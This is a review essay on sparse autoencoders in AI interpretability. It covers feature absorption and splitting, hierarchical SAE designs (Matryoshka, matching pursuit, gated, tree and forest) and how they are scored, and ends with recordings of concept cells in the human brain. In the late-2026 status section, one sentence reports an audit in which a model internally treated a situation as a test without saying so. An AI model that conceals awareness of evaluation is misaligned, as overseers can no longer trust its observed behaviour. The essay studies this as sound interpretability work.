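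The tilted latent fires on every animal, so measuring its recall would not reveal a problem. But using its vector to steer a model towards "animal" would also push the model towards "dog".

Dorrell derives a general version of this result. If "labrador" is never present without "dog", an optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador" must mix some of the labrador direction into the "dog" latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Giving "labrador" its own latent removes the cause of hedging but makes absorption possible, so changing the dictionary's size can replace one error with the other.

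### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The worked example compares only two dictionaries. Dorrell asks what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve. For latents 1 and 2, one necessary condition is that

−cos(w₁, w₂) lies within the range of (z₂ − z̄₂)/z̄₂ on inputs where z₁ = 0

where z̄₂ is the average strength of latent 2 over all inputs. If latent 2 is silent, the expression equals −1. If it fires at twice its average strength, the expression equals 1. Two unrelated latents easily meet the condition, because while one is silent the other is sometimes silent and sometimes strong. The range then covers every possible cosine.

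Suppose latent 1 represents "animal" and latent 2 represents "dog". Whenever "animal" is inactive, "dog" is too, so the only value in the range is −1. The cosine must therefore be 1, which would make the two vectors identical. So an optimal dictionary cannot contain two different latents where one fires only when the other does.

Splitting and absorption both remove such pairs. Splitting replaces the "animal" latent with separate latents for dogs, cats and so on, which never fire together. Absorption does the same but keeps a latent for the remaining animals.

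Dorrell checked the condition on SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. On text like the training data, there were no violations among the roughly 14 million pairs formed by about 3,700 active latents. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to involve nested latents. Finding no nested latents in an SAE of this type on its own training data is therefore not evidence that the network is flat, because the SAE's objective would remove them even if the network were hierarchical.

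By the same reasoning, splitting has no natural end. If two latents fire on an input, a single latent that points in the activation's direction can reconstruct it with a lower sparsity penalty, as the merged latent did for dogs. With unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary can have a separate latent for every input. The level of detail in a dictionary therefore depends partly on how many latents the researcher allowed.

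These results describe the best possible solutions, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial activations built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, varying the proportion of nested pairs. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features, and none contained the merged latents that theory predicts for nested pairs. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its best-matching latent, and about 12 to 28 times as many latents fired as there were features present. Doubling the training time in one setting barely helped.

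Plascencia used the standard L1 design without later improvements. When no features were nested, about eight were present at once, more than in many artificial tests. Other SAEs may do better. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs accurately and still miss the right features, and that absorption is only one way it can miss them.

### Whether latents are the model's own units

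Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether an SAE can find a unique and complete list of a model's basic features. They first used SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the inserted latents replaced similar ones, but others improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked.

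Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the latents that larger ones add are often combinations of simpler latents, not just the missing basic features. Leask and colleagues found this by training "meta-SAEs", which treat the vectors in one SAE's dictionary as data and break them down. In an example that Chanin and colleagues quote from related work, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

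Absorption would produce such combinations, since an absorbed "dog" latent with the vector (p + d)/√2 should break down into "animal" and "dog". The result is evidence against treating latents as basic units, but it does not show that the network has no basic units. A meta-SAE cannot settle whether it does, because it has its own sparsity rule.

SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn very different concepts if they start from different random weights, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*.

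Peng and colleagues offer the most detailed defence. They prove that if a network's activations are built from a fixed set of sparse features, then under certain conditions larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. On this account, differences between dictionaries don't rule out a fixed set of features, because each finds only some of them. They tested three predictions on embeddings from Gemini and Llama-Embed-Nemotron, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

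- Common features should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70% of the vectors in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary.
- Dictionaries trained on different data should overlap. Between 26% and 59% of vectors matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.
- Parent latents lost to splitting should return in larger dictionaries. For prefixes, places and biological species, the average F1 score at every level of the hierarchy was highest at about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

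Their theory differs from Dorrell's in two assumptions that matter for the dog example. It limits the number of active latents but does not penalize their total strength, so turning off "animal" on dogs has no benefit if the SAE is within that limit. It also allows a child to be stronger than its parent. For the activation p + 2d, a dictionary with the vectors p and (p + d)/√2 would have to subtract p, which non-negative strengths do not allow, so absorption would cause errors in the rebuilt activation.

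When Peng and colleagues let more latents fire in the smaller dictionaries, the "a" latent was no longer temporarily lost. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from overly strict sparsity limits. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is worse in sparser SAEs, although they doubt that changing the size or sparsity is enough to solve it.

The cosine test for persistence is lenient. Peng and colleagues counted two vectors as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. The absorbed "dog" vector in the worked example has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal", so it would count as a match for "animal" even though it fires only on dogs. They also compared firing patterns, which avoids this problem, and found that 60% of Gemini latents and 66% of Nemotron latents persisted. Both models produce embeddings of whole texts, so the results may not carry over to the activations inside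 a model that generates text.

Even in a stable dictionary, nested firing does not by itself establish a hierarchy of kinds. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from the largest Gemini dictionary by comparing when latents fired. One chain runs from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns", but another runs from "music" to "jazz" to "John Coltrane", who is a musician, not a kind of jazz.

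Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects the premise that researchers need a dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes that a network's own neurons are its natural units and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job. Goodfire also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its loss by only 2.9%, according to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

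Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how many weak firings are included and on what counts as one job. A neuron with one main job could also have low recall, like a latent. In his image models, something like feature splitting appears in the networks themselves. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for specific cars. If this is feature splitting, some differences in detail between dictionaries may have counterparts in the networks, but researchers would have to compare networks of different sizes to find them.

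### Comparisons with probes and random networks

Probes did better than single latents in the first-letter experiment, but the comparison was uneven because only the probes had labelled examples. If researchers already have labels for the concept "animal", a probe is the more natural way to detect it. An SAE is more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody has labelled, which researchers can then test with a probe.

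Results on steering conflict. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions the AxBench benchmark paper, whose title states that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", and a reply arguing that SAEs can outperform such baselines. Absorption and hedging are one reason to expect mixed results, since a latent's vector may contain more than its name suggests.

Meaningful latent names are not strong evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that SAEs, like probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word "owl" even though the network has not been trained. A suitable null baseline is an SAE of the same size and sparsity, trained on a copy of the network with randomised weights. To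 test for hierarchy, researchers should compare how well the two SAEs recover categories such as "bird", whose members' names have little spelling in common, rather than how many latents have sensible names.

### Where the method stands in late 2026

The leading laboratories now put less emphasis on breaking a whole model down into parts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had earlier published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making AI safe and measures its progress on them.

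*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that developers need to investigate cases where models have behaved badly.

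Despite this change, Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool" and presented a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Leask and colleagues think SAEs may remain useful even if they do not find a model's basic units, as long as researchers choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

Anthropic has also developed an alternative that doesn't use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. A description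 might mention both "dog" and "animal", but researchers still need probes or dictionaries to tell whether the vector for one builds on the vector for the other.

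## Dictionaries built to be hierarchical, and how to judge them

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several SAE designs that discourage absorption or explicitly link parent and child latents. Some make absorption much rarer. But a parent and child can fire together without being related in meaning, so researchers need separate tests of whether the hierarchy makes sense.

### Nested dictionaries and nested sparsity

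A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains small dictionaries inside larger ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train the first few latents to rebuild the activation without help from the rest, and do the same for successively larger sets. The main loss adds up the errors of all the nested dictionaries:

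L = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

Here ĥₘ is the activation rebuilt from the first m latents. A separate rule limits how many latents fire on average. The smallest dictionary does best if it uses its few latents for general concepts.

In the earlier example, most animals have the activation p, dogs have p + d, and dogs make up 30% of the animals. Suppose the inner dictionary has only the "animal" latent, with vector p. If that latent fires on dogs, the inner dictionary reconstructs p but not d, so the squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire on dogs, the error is 2. Absorption therefore doubles the inner dictionary's average error from 0.3 to 0.6, which can outweigh the benefit of greater sparsity.

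However, the inner dictionary is narrow, which causes hedging. If the errors of the inner and full dictionaries count equally and there is no sparsity penalty, the best vector for "animal" in this example is about 0.98p + 0.20d. This is closer to p than the best vector for a dictionary with only one latent, 0.94p + 0.35d, but it still contains some "dog".

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the latent for female words did not fire on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" latent fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female words still fired on the name. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate in the first-letter test was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting. The Matryoshka SAE explained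 slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nesting does not remove every failure, and they look for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest the sparsity levels instead of the dictionaries. Their SAE rebuilds each activation from its k₁ strongest latents, then from its k₂ strongest, and so on:

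L = Σᵢ αᵢ ‖h − ĥᵢ‖²

The weight αᵢ sets the importance of each level. Any latent can take part at any level if it activates strongly enough on that input, so the latents have no fixed order from general to specific.

They tested this version on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With more weight on the sparser levels, it left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% for a TopK SAE with k = 256. But about 17% of its latents were active on an average image, compared with 10% for the TopK SAE, so the better reconstruction may come from using more latents.

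### Explaining the remainder step by step

An ordinary SAE computes the strengths of all its latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder, r = h, and repeats two steps:

1. Find the latent j whose vector has the largest dot product with r, and set zⱼ = wⱼ · r.
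2. Subtract its contribution: r ← r − zⱼwⱼ.

Training minimises the final remainder. After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the vector just used, so the next latent must capture something that vector did not. Costa and colleagues chose the method because it suits the right angles between levels that Park and colleagues had reported. The method also lets researchers add more steps after training, and an extra step never increases the error.

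One test of matching pursuit used artificial activations built from 20 concepts. Eleven were top-level concepts, and three of these had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but made siblings point partly away from each other, unlike in the data. Matching pursuit recovered both the separation between levels and the relations among siblings, unless the siblings were very similar.

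This success does not carry over to language models. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that matching pursuit reconstructed GPT-2 small's activations better than the other designs they tried, but had more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. The dog example suggests why. Suppose the dictionary contains p and the merged vector (p + d)/√2. For a dog, the dot product is 1 with p and 1.41 with the merged vector, so the algorithm picks the merged vector. That one step reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the "animal" latent never fires on dogs. Matching pursuit makes the latents it selects different from one another, but a parent and child that share content are similar.

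### Letting a child fire only under its parent

The design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* gives every general latent a small SAE of its own. The reconstruction is

ĥ = Σⱼ (zⱼwⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Dⱼh))

where the sum runs over the k strongest parents. For each parent j, the matrix Dⱼ maps the activation into a small space, SAEⱼ picks the single strongest child there, and Uⱼ maps the result back. The gate is the restriction to active parents, because the children of a silent parent cannot contribute. The main part of the loss is

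‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.1 ‖h − ĥ_parents‖²

The second term makes the parents useful on their own, and small extra penalties promote sparsity and reduce overlap between parents. The design adds little computation because it skips the children of inactive parents.

On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE. One parent latent fired on words about marriage in several languages, and its children included latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

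In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used a similar gate in an image model that had labels only for broad concepts. On artificial kitchen scenes, where the correct answers were known, the method found ingredients such as "apple" and varieties such as "red apple". On average, a latent for an ingredient ranked a random image containing it above one without it about 80% of the time, compared with 79% for varieties. These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance because they exclude any discovered concept that did not match a known one with a score above 70%.

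Cao and colleagues extended the gate to several layers of latents. Their Tree SAE also uses the Matryoshka loss, which trains the top layer to reconstruct the activation by itself, the top two layers to reconstruct it together, and so on. Training periodically moves inactive child latents to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

They added the second requirement because two latents can fire together without being parent and child. One latent fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", always in places where the time latent was weakly active. A rule based only on firing would make the political latent a child of the time latent. A latent that fired on 20% of all tokens, with no clear meaning, had many false children under this rule.

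To exclude these pairs, Cao and colleagues train a probe for the child's concept and compare its vector v with the vectors of both latents:

S = min(v · w_child, v · w_parent)

A pair scores highly only if both latents help to rebuild the child's concept. More pairs passed this test in the Tree SAE than in the other designs, and its absorption was about as low as a Matryoshka SAE's. Its training loss favours pairs that pass, so the comparison is biased towards it. Some of its pairs still failed, and its rigid structure left more latents permanently inactive than in other designs.

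### Learning a forest

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train several dictionaries of increasing size and learn the links between them. Each latent in a larger dictionary can have one parent in the next smaller one. Every dictionary has its own ordinary SAE loss, and each parent adds

0.01 × ‖f_parent − Σ f_child‖²

where f is a latent's contribution to the reconstruction, or its strength times its vector. This term pushes the children's contributions to add up to the parent's. During training, the procedure also occasionally swaps a parent for its children when rebuilding an activation. Every 5,000 steps, it reassigns each latent to the most similar parent and leaves the 20% with the weakest matches unattached.

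A forest represents a hierarchy differently from a gated SAE. Each dictionary in a forest reconstructs the whole activation by itself, so a "dog" latent in a large dictionary can fire without an "animal" latent in the same dictionary. The "animal" latent belongs to a smaller dictionary, which represents the same dog in less detail.

On Gemma 2 2B, one tree went from words about time, to daily and longer timescales, to narrower latents such as one for "today" and "tonight". The largest dictionary explained 71.0% of the variance, compared with 71.2% for an ordinary SAE of the same size, but it scored better on absorption (0.92 against 0.84, where higher is better).

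Luo and colleagues compared the forest with separately trained SAEs that they linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. When a child feature was active, its parent was more likely to be active in the forest than in the linked SAEs. A language model shown examples for each pair also judged more of the forest's links to be hierarchical. This second result is more informative because the loss partly trains for the first.

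### What a good hierarchy requires

Each of these studies used its own tests. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out common requirements and a score for each. The first is that each latent be interpretable. They measure this roughly by the average similarity between the images on which a latent fires, weighted toward those on which it fires strongly. This score also measures how specific the latent is, since pictures of owls resemble one another more than pictures of animals do. The other requirements concern parent and child latents.

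| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| The child is more specific | share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are alike | average cosine between the typical images of a parent's children |
| An active child implies an active parent | share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires |
| The parent is at least as strong | share of joint firings in which the parent's strength equals or exceeds the child's |
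| The parent often has an active child | share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, when any child is active |

The last four scores need only a table of activations. Suppose a "bird" latent has one child, "owl", and the two latents have these strengths on six photographs of birds:

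| Photograph | "Bird" | "Owl" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

"Owl" fires on four photographs, and "bird" fires on three of them, so the implication score is 3/4, or 0.75. In two of those three, "bird" is at least as strong as "owl" (0.67). "Bird" fires on five photographs in total, and "owl" also fires on three of them (0.6). Across the four photographs where "owl" fires, "bird" gets weaker as "owl" gets stronger, so the rank correlation is −1.

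Researchers should compare an implication score with the parent's overall firing rate. A parent that fires on 95% of all photographs will seem to be implied by almost any other latent, as with the meaningless parent that Cao and colleagues found.

Grandien and colleagues also use "hierarchy" to cover more than kinds and their subkinds. They count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis.

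### Six designs on the same images

Grandien and colleagues trained six SAE designs on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, and Gemma 4 E2B is a Google language model that accepts images. The designs included an ordinary TopK SAE and EWG-SAE, which applies different sparsity penalties to separate groups of latents. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents, of which 64 were active at a time.

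Only the gated design comes with explicit links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked two latents if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's firing, weighted by how strongly the child fired. In the worked example this weighted share is (1 + 3 + 6)/18, or 0.56, so "bird" and "owl" would not be linked. They then removed redundant links, tiny fragments and latents with very many children. The 90% rule guarantees high implication scores, so the other scores are more informative.

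| Design | Variance unexplained, CLIP (%) | Latents in the graph, CLIP | Latents at level 3 or below: CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0 | 2,120 | 80 | 102 | 28 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6 | 974 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7 | 1,012 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2 | 3,341 | 1,147 | 315 | 588 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
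| Gated | 11.5 | 6,137 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the graphs have about two levels. Even in the ordinary TopK SAE, a third of the latents belonged to a graph, and children were usually more specific than their parents. But parents seldom had an active child, and the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. Nesting the dictionaries made parents and children fire together more often, but most of the resulting latents were general, and children were no more specific than expected by chance.

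Nesting the sparsity levels gave by far the deepest graph, but concepts became clearly more specific only between the first and second levels, with little change below. On CLIP, about 1,700 latents fired together with a sibling on more than half of the images where either fired, so many of them may be near-duplicates rather than finer concepts.

The gated design guarantees that a child fires only with its parent, but here the children had little meaning. One parent latent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution. The images that most strongly activated one of its children had no visible theme, and its other children had no clear connection to the parent. Across the graph, children were almost never more specific than their parents. The score seems sound, because it correctly ordered 94% of the links in ImageNet's own hierarchy. The gated design also lost its reconstruction advantage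 when all the designs had the same number of active latents.

Matching pursuit reconstructed the images best but produced no graph on CLIP. On Gemma 4, it produced a single group of one parent and its children in two of three training runs. Grandien and colleagues suggest that subtracting each latent's contribution prevents similar latents from firing together. With a looser rule for links, matching pursuit produced a graph of about 500 latents on CLIP, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of the links.

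### Soft absorption

In the worked example, the "bird" latent weakens as "owl" gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, in which the parent is silent when the child is active. The average correlation between parent and child strengths was positive in every design that produced a graph, but each design had a substantial number of parents for which the correlation was negative.

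A small calculation shows how this can happen even if the network represents the parent equally strongly every time. Suppose a dog's activation is p + cd, where c measures how clearly the input shows a dog. The dictionary has an "animal" latent with vector p and a "dog" latent with vector 0.6p + 0.8d, which contains some of "animal". The only way to rebuild the activation exactly is with the strengths

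z_animal = 1 − 0.75c and z_dog = 1.25c

| Clarity of the dog, c | "Animal" in the network | "Animal" latent | "Dog" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 |

When c reaches about 1.33, the "animal" latent stops activating and soft absorption becomes hard absorption. The total strength is 1 + 0.5c, compared with 1 + c for separate latents, so both forms of absorption incur a lower L1 penalty. Grandien and colleagues suggest that avoiding absorption may require relaxing the sparsity limits.

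A parent concept can be weaker than its child without this being an error. In one graph, "egg" was a child of "chicken", and a model can reasonably be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that a chicken laid it. Scores that compare the strength of parents and children are therefore more useful as averages over many images than as rules for each image.

### Steering with hierarchical latents

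A hierarchy could make steering simpler. To remove every animal from a model's representation, a developer could turn off "animal" and all the latents below it without finding each one separately. To remove only dogs, they would turn off "dog" and leave "animal" active.

Soft absorption disrupts the second edit. In the example above, with c = 1, the activation is p + d and the "animal" latent has a strength of 0.25. Silencing "dog" leaves 0.25p, so the edit also removes three-quarters of "animal". Grandien and colleagues argue that the scores for joint firing matter most for steering, provided that the parent and child already make sense. The scores for meaning matter more for exploring what a dictionary contains.

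Existing tests of such edits give mixed results. Bussmann and colleagues silenced the latents for one class and checked classifiers that read the edited activations. The Matryoshka SAE disturbed other classes less than six alternatives did. A related test removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On this test, Luo and colleagues' largest forest dictionary scored 0.32, slightly below an ordinary SAE's 0.34. Hill and colleagues let a person correct the concepts their image model had discovered, and correcting a child concept also updated its parent. The corrections improved the model's answers for some concepts, but for others they had no effect or made the answers worse. None of these tests measured how editing a parent latent changes the text that a language model writes.

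### Whether the hierarchy comes from the network, the data or the training rule

With the same CLIP representations, one design produced an empty graph and another produced a graph with more than 1,000 latents below the second level. The number of levels in such a graph therefore cannot be taken as a property of CLIP. Grandien and colleagues found similar differences between designs on all three image models and concluded that the training method is the main obstacle to good hierarchies.

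At one extreme, researchers supply the whole tree. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) builds a dictionary from the differences between parent and child concepts in a given taxonomy, then uses a version of matching pursuit to follow a path such as animal, mammal, cat. This can make a classifier's explanations more consistent, but it cannot show whether the network would have grouped the concepts that way. A gate also imposes a hierarchy, but it fixes only the tree's shape, not the concepts in it.

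The network's training can also shape the result. In the deepest CLIP graph, a parent latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These scenes look different, but CLIP learned from captions, and "pool" in English can mean a swimming pool or a form of billiards. The grouping is probably a real feature of CLIP, although it is not a hierarchy of kinds. The sibling similarity score is unlikely to reveal this problem because it measures image similarity using CLIP itself. Training the same SAE on DINOv2, which was trained without captions, would be a good test. If the group disappeared, language would be the likely cause.

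Other links arise because things appear together in the images. One parent in the same graph responded mainly to birds against an open sky, and its children included latents for the moon and for plants. Researchers can test such a link with images that show one thing without the other. If a "tennis" latent fires on a racket in a shop window, with no court or players, the link between tennis and rackets does not depend on the rest of the scene.

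Three controls would separate the remaining explanations:

- **Shuffled firing.** Researchers can shuffle each latent's strengths among the images, which keeps how often it fires but breaks its relation to other latents. Any links that remain come from firing rates alone.
- **Artificial flat activations.** If a design finds a tree in activations built from unrelated features, its training rule creates the tree. A gated SAE would still have perfect implication here, so that score is no evidence about the network.
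- **A randomised network.** The random-weights baseline for ordinary SAEs works here too, and it measures how much of the hierarchy comes from the images.

The randomised network is the most important of these controls for deciding whether the trained network learned the hierarchy. If it did, the trained network should produce more links that match an independent taxonomy, such as WordNet, than the randomised network does, and not just a larger or deeper graph.

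### From images to text

Grandien and colleagues gave Gemma 4 images without a prompt and recorded its activations only at the positions of image patches, so their results don't show how the model represents text. Their CLIP and DINOv2 representations each summarise a whole picture, so "tennis" and "racket" can both be active simply because both are in the scene. It is a separate question whether a language model's activation at the word "racket" contains "tennis" when the surrounding text does not mention the sport.

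Some of the findings agree with separate work on text. Matryoshka training reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B, and matching pursuit reconstructed well but captured hierarchy poorly in GPT-2. The evidence on gating is mixed. The gated SAE's children were mostly meaningless on images, but its published examples from Gemma 2 2B are sensible, and Cao and colleagues found many coherent pairs using a gated design on GPT-2. Their design gives reconstruction from the parents alone the same weight as the full reconstruction, whereas the simpler gated SAE gives it a weight of only 0.1. This difference may matter as much as the change from images to text. Training both designs on the same language model and applying all of Grandien and colleagues' scores would help separate the two explanations.

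## What recordings show about concepts in the brain

Neuroscientists asked whether the brain has a separate cell for each concept long before sparse autoencoders existed. Electrode recordings from the brains of surgical patients have partly settled the question. They show that single cells can be highly selective, but that the combined activity of many cells often follows categories such as food and animals.

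### From a joke to concept cells

The term "grandmother cell" is shorthand for the idea that one cell represents one concept. It comes from a story that the cognitive scientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, about an imaginary neurosurgeon who found several thousand "mother cells", which fired only in response to a mother. The surgeon removed them all from a man obsessed with his mother, then studied "grandmother cells". Few scientists wanted to defend the idea, though Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar in 1967, under the name "gnostic" cells.

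Some neurons in the human brain respond to the same meaning in different forms, and researchers call them concept cells. The evidence comes from people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where their seizures start, and fine wires at the tips can record single neurons. Most of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the amygdala and the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron there that fired to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, a review of research on consciousness, explains that such cells can also respond to a person's written name or to a synthetic voice saying it. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes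 an amygdala cell that fired to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word.

### Why one cell is not one concept

*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston cell did not fire when she appeared next to Brad Pitt, but did fire in response to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, note that the cell did not respond to the rest of the cast, so it did not represent the category "*Friends* actors". They also describe a cell that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*. Such links can form within hours. After patients learned to pair two unrelated pictures, some cells that had responded to one of them began to respond to both.

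Many cells must also represent each concept. If only one neuron in a region of 100 million represented Aniston, researchers recording 100 neurons would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. They find concept cells far more often than that. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) cites estimates that a concept activates between 0.2% and 1% of cells.

The same arithmetic limits what a selective response can prove. If each concept activates 0.5% of cells, the average cell responds to 0.5% of concepts. For someone who knows 20,000 concepts, that is 100 concepts per cell. In a test with 100 pictures of different concepts, the average cell would respond to only 0.5 pictures, so a cell that fires to one picture may also respond to dozens of concepts the researchers never showed. A silent cell might also be a concept cell for something outside the test, as *Episodic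 memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* points out. In that study, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the written name.

Researchers disagree about what connects the pictures a cell responds to. A recent study attributed some responses to faces that look alike, rather than to people the patient associates with each other. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted any firing two standard deviations above the baseline as a response. If the baseline varies roughly normally, noise alone would exceed that threshold about 2% of the time, more often than the estimated rate of real responses.

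Single cells in the medial temporal lobe often link concepts from different categories, so they fit neither a flat list with one cell per concept nor a taxonomy.

### Categories across many cells

Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, studied all the cells they recorded, not just the selective ones. They recorded 4,917 units (each a single neuron or a few that the electrode cannot separate) from 25 epilepsy patients. This is a large sample for the field, but it averages about 200 units per patient, out of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a brain. The patients saw 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, fruit and furniture.

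Only 785 units clearly responded to any picture, and 57% of the responsive units in the hippocampus responded to just one picture. But when Reber and colleagues compared the firing of all units together, pictures from the same category produced similar patterns. Grouping the patterns by similarity recovered the ten categories almost perfectly in the amygdala and hippocampus. The categories also formed larger groups. In the amygdala, one group contained fruit and man-made food, another contained birds, insects and wild animals, and a third contained man-made objects.

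A small example shows how narrow cells can produce a hierarchy together. Suppose eight cells respond to four pictures as follows.

| Picture | Cells that fire | Cosine with "owl" |
|---|---|---|
| owl | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| robin | 1, 2, 4 | 0.67 |
| trout | 3, 4, 5 | 0.33 |
| saw | 6, 7, 8 | 0 |

No cell fires to all three animals, so there is no "animal" cell, but the similarities between patterns still follow the taxonomy.

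The patients had to say whether each picture showed something natural or man-made, which may have sharpened that division in the hippocampus. The task cannot explain why fruit was grouped with man-made food, because the two require opposite answers. Simple measures of visual similarity did not reproduce the groups either. A classifier trained on half the pictures in each category classified the other half well above chance, but Reber and colleagues did not hold out a whole category, such as birds, to test for a shared "animal" component. Their results favour a mixed arrangement, in which individual cells are selective and the activity of the population is hierarchical.

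### Whether context changes the response

If concept cells represent a person regardless of the situation, they should fire similarly in different stories about that person. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this on nine epilepsy patients. Each patient learned four short stories, usually two about each of two people. In one, the storyteller met Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls. Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people (or, in five cases, places), and 32 of those fired similarly in both stories. When the patients retold the stories from memory, none of the 22 responsive units recorded at that stage fired differently between the two contexts. A classifier using all the units identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

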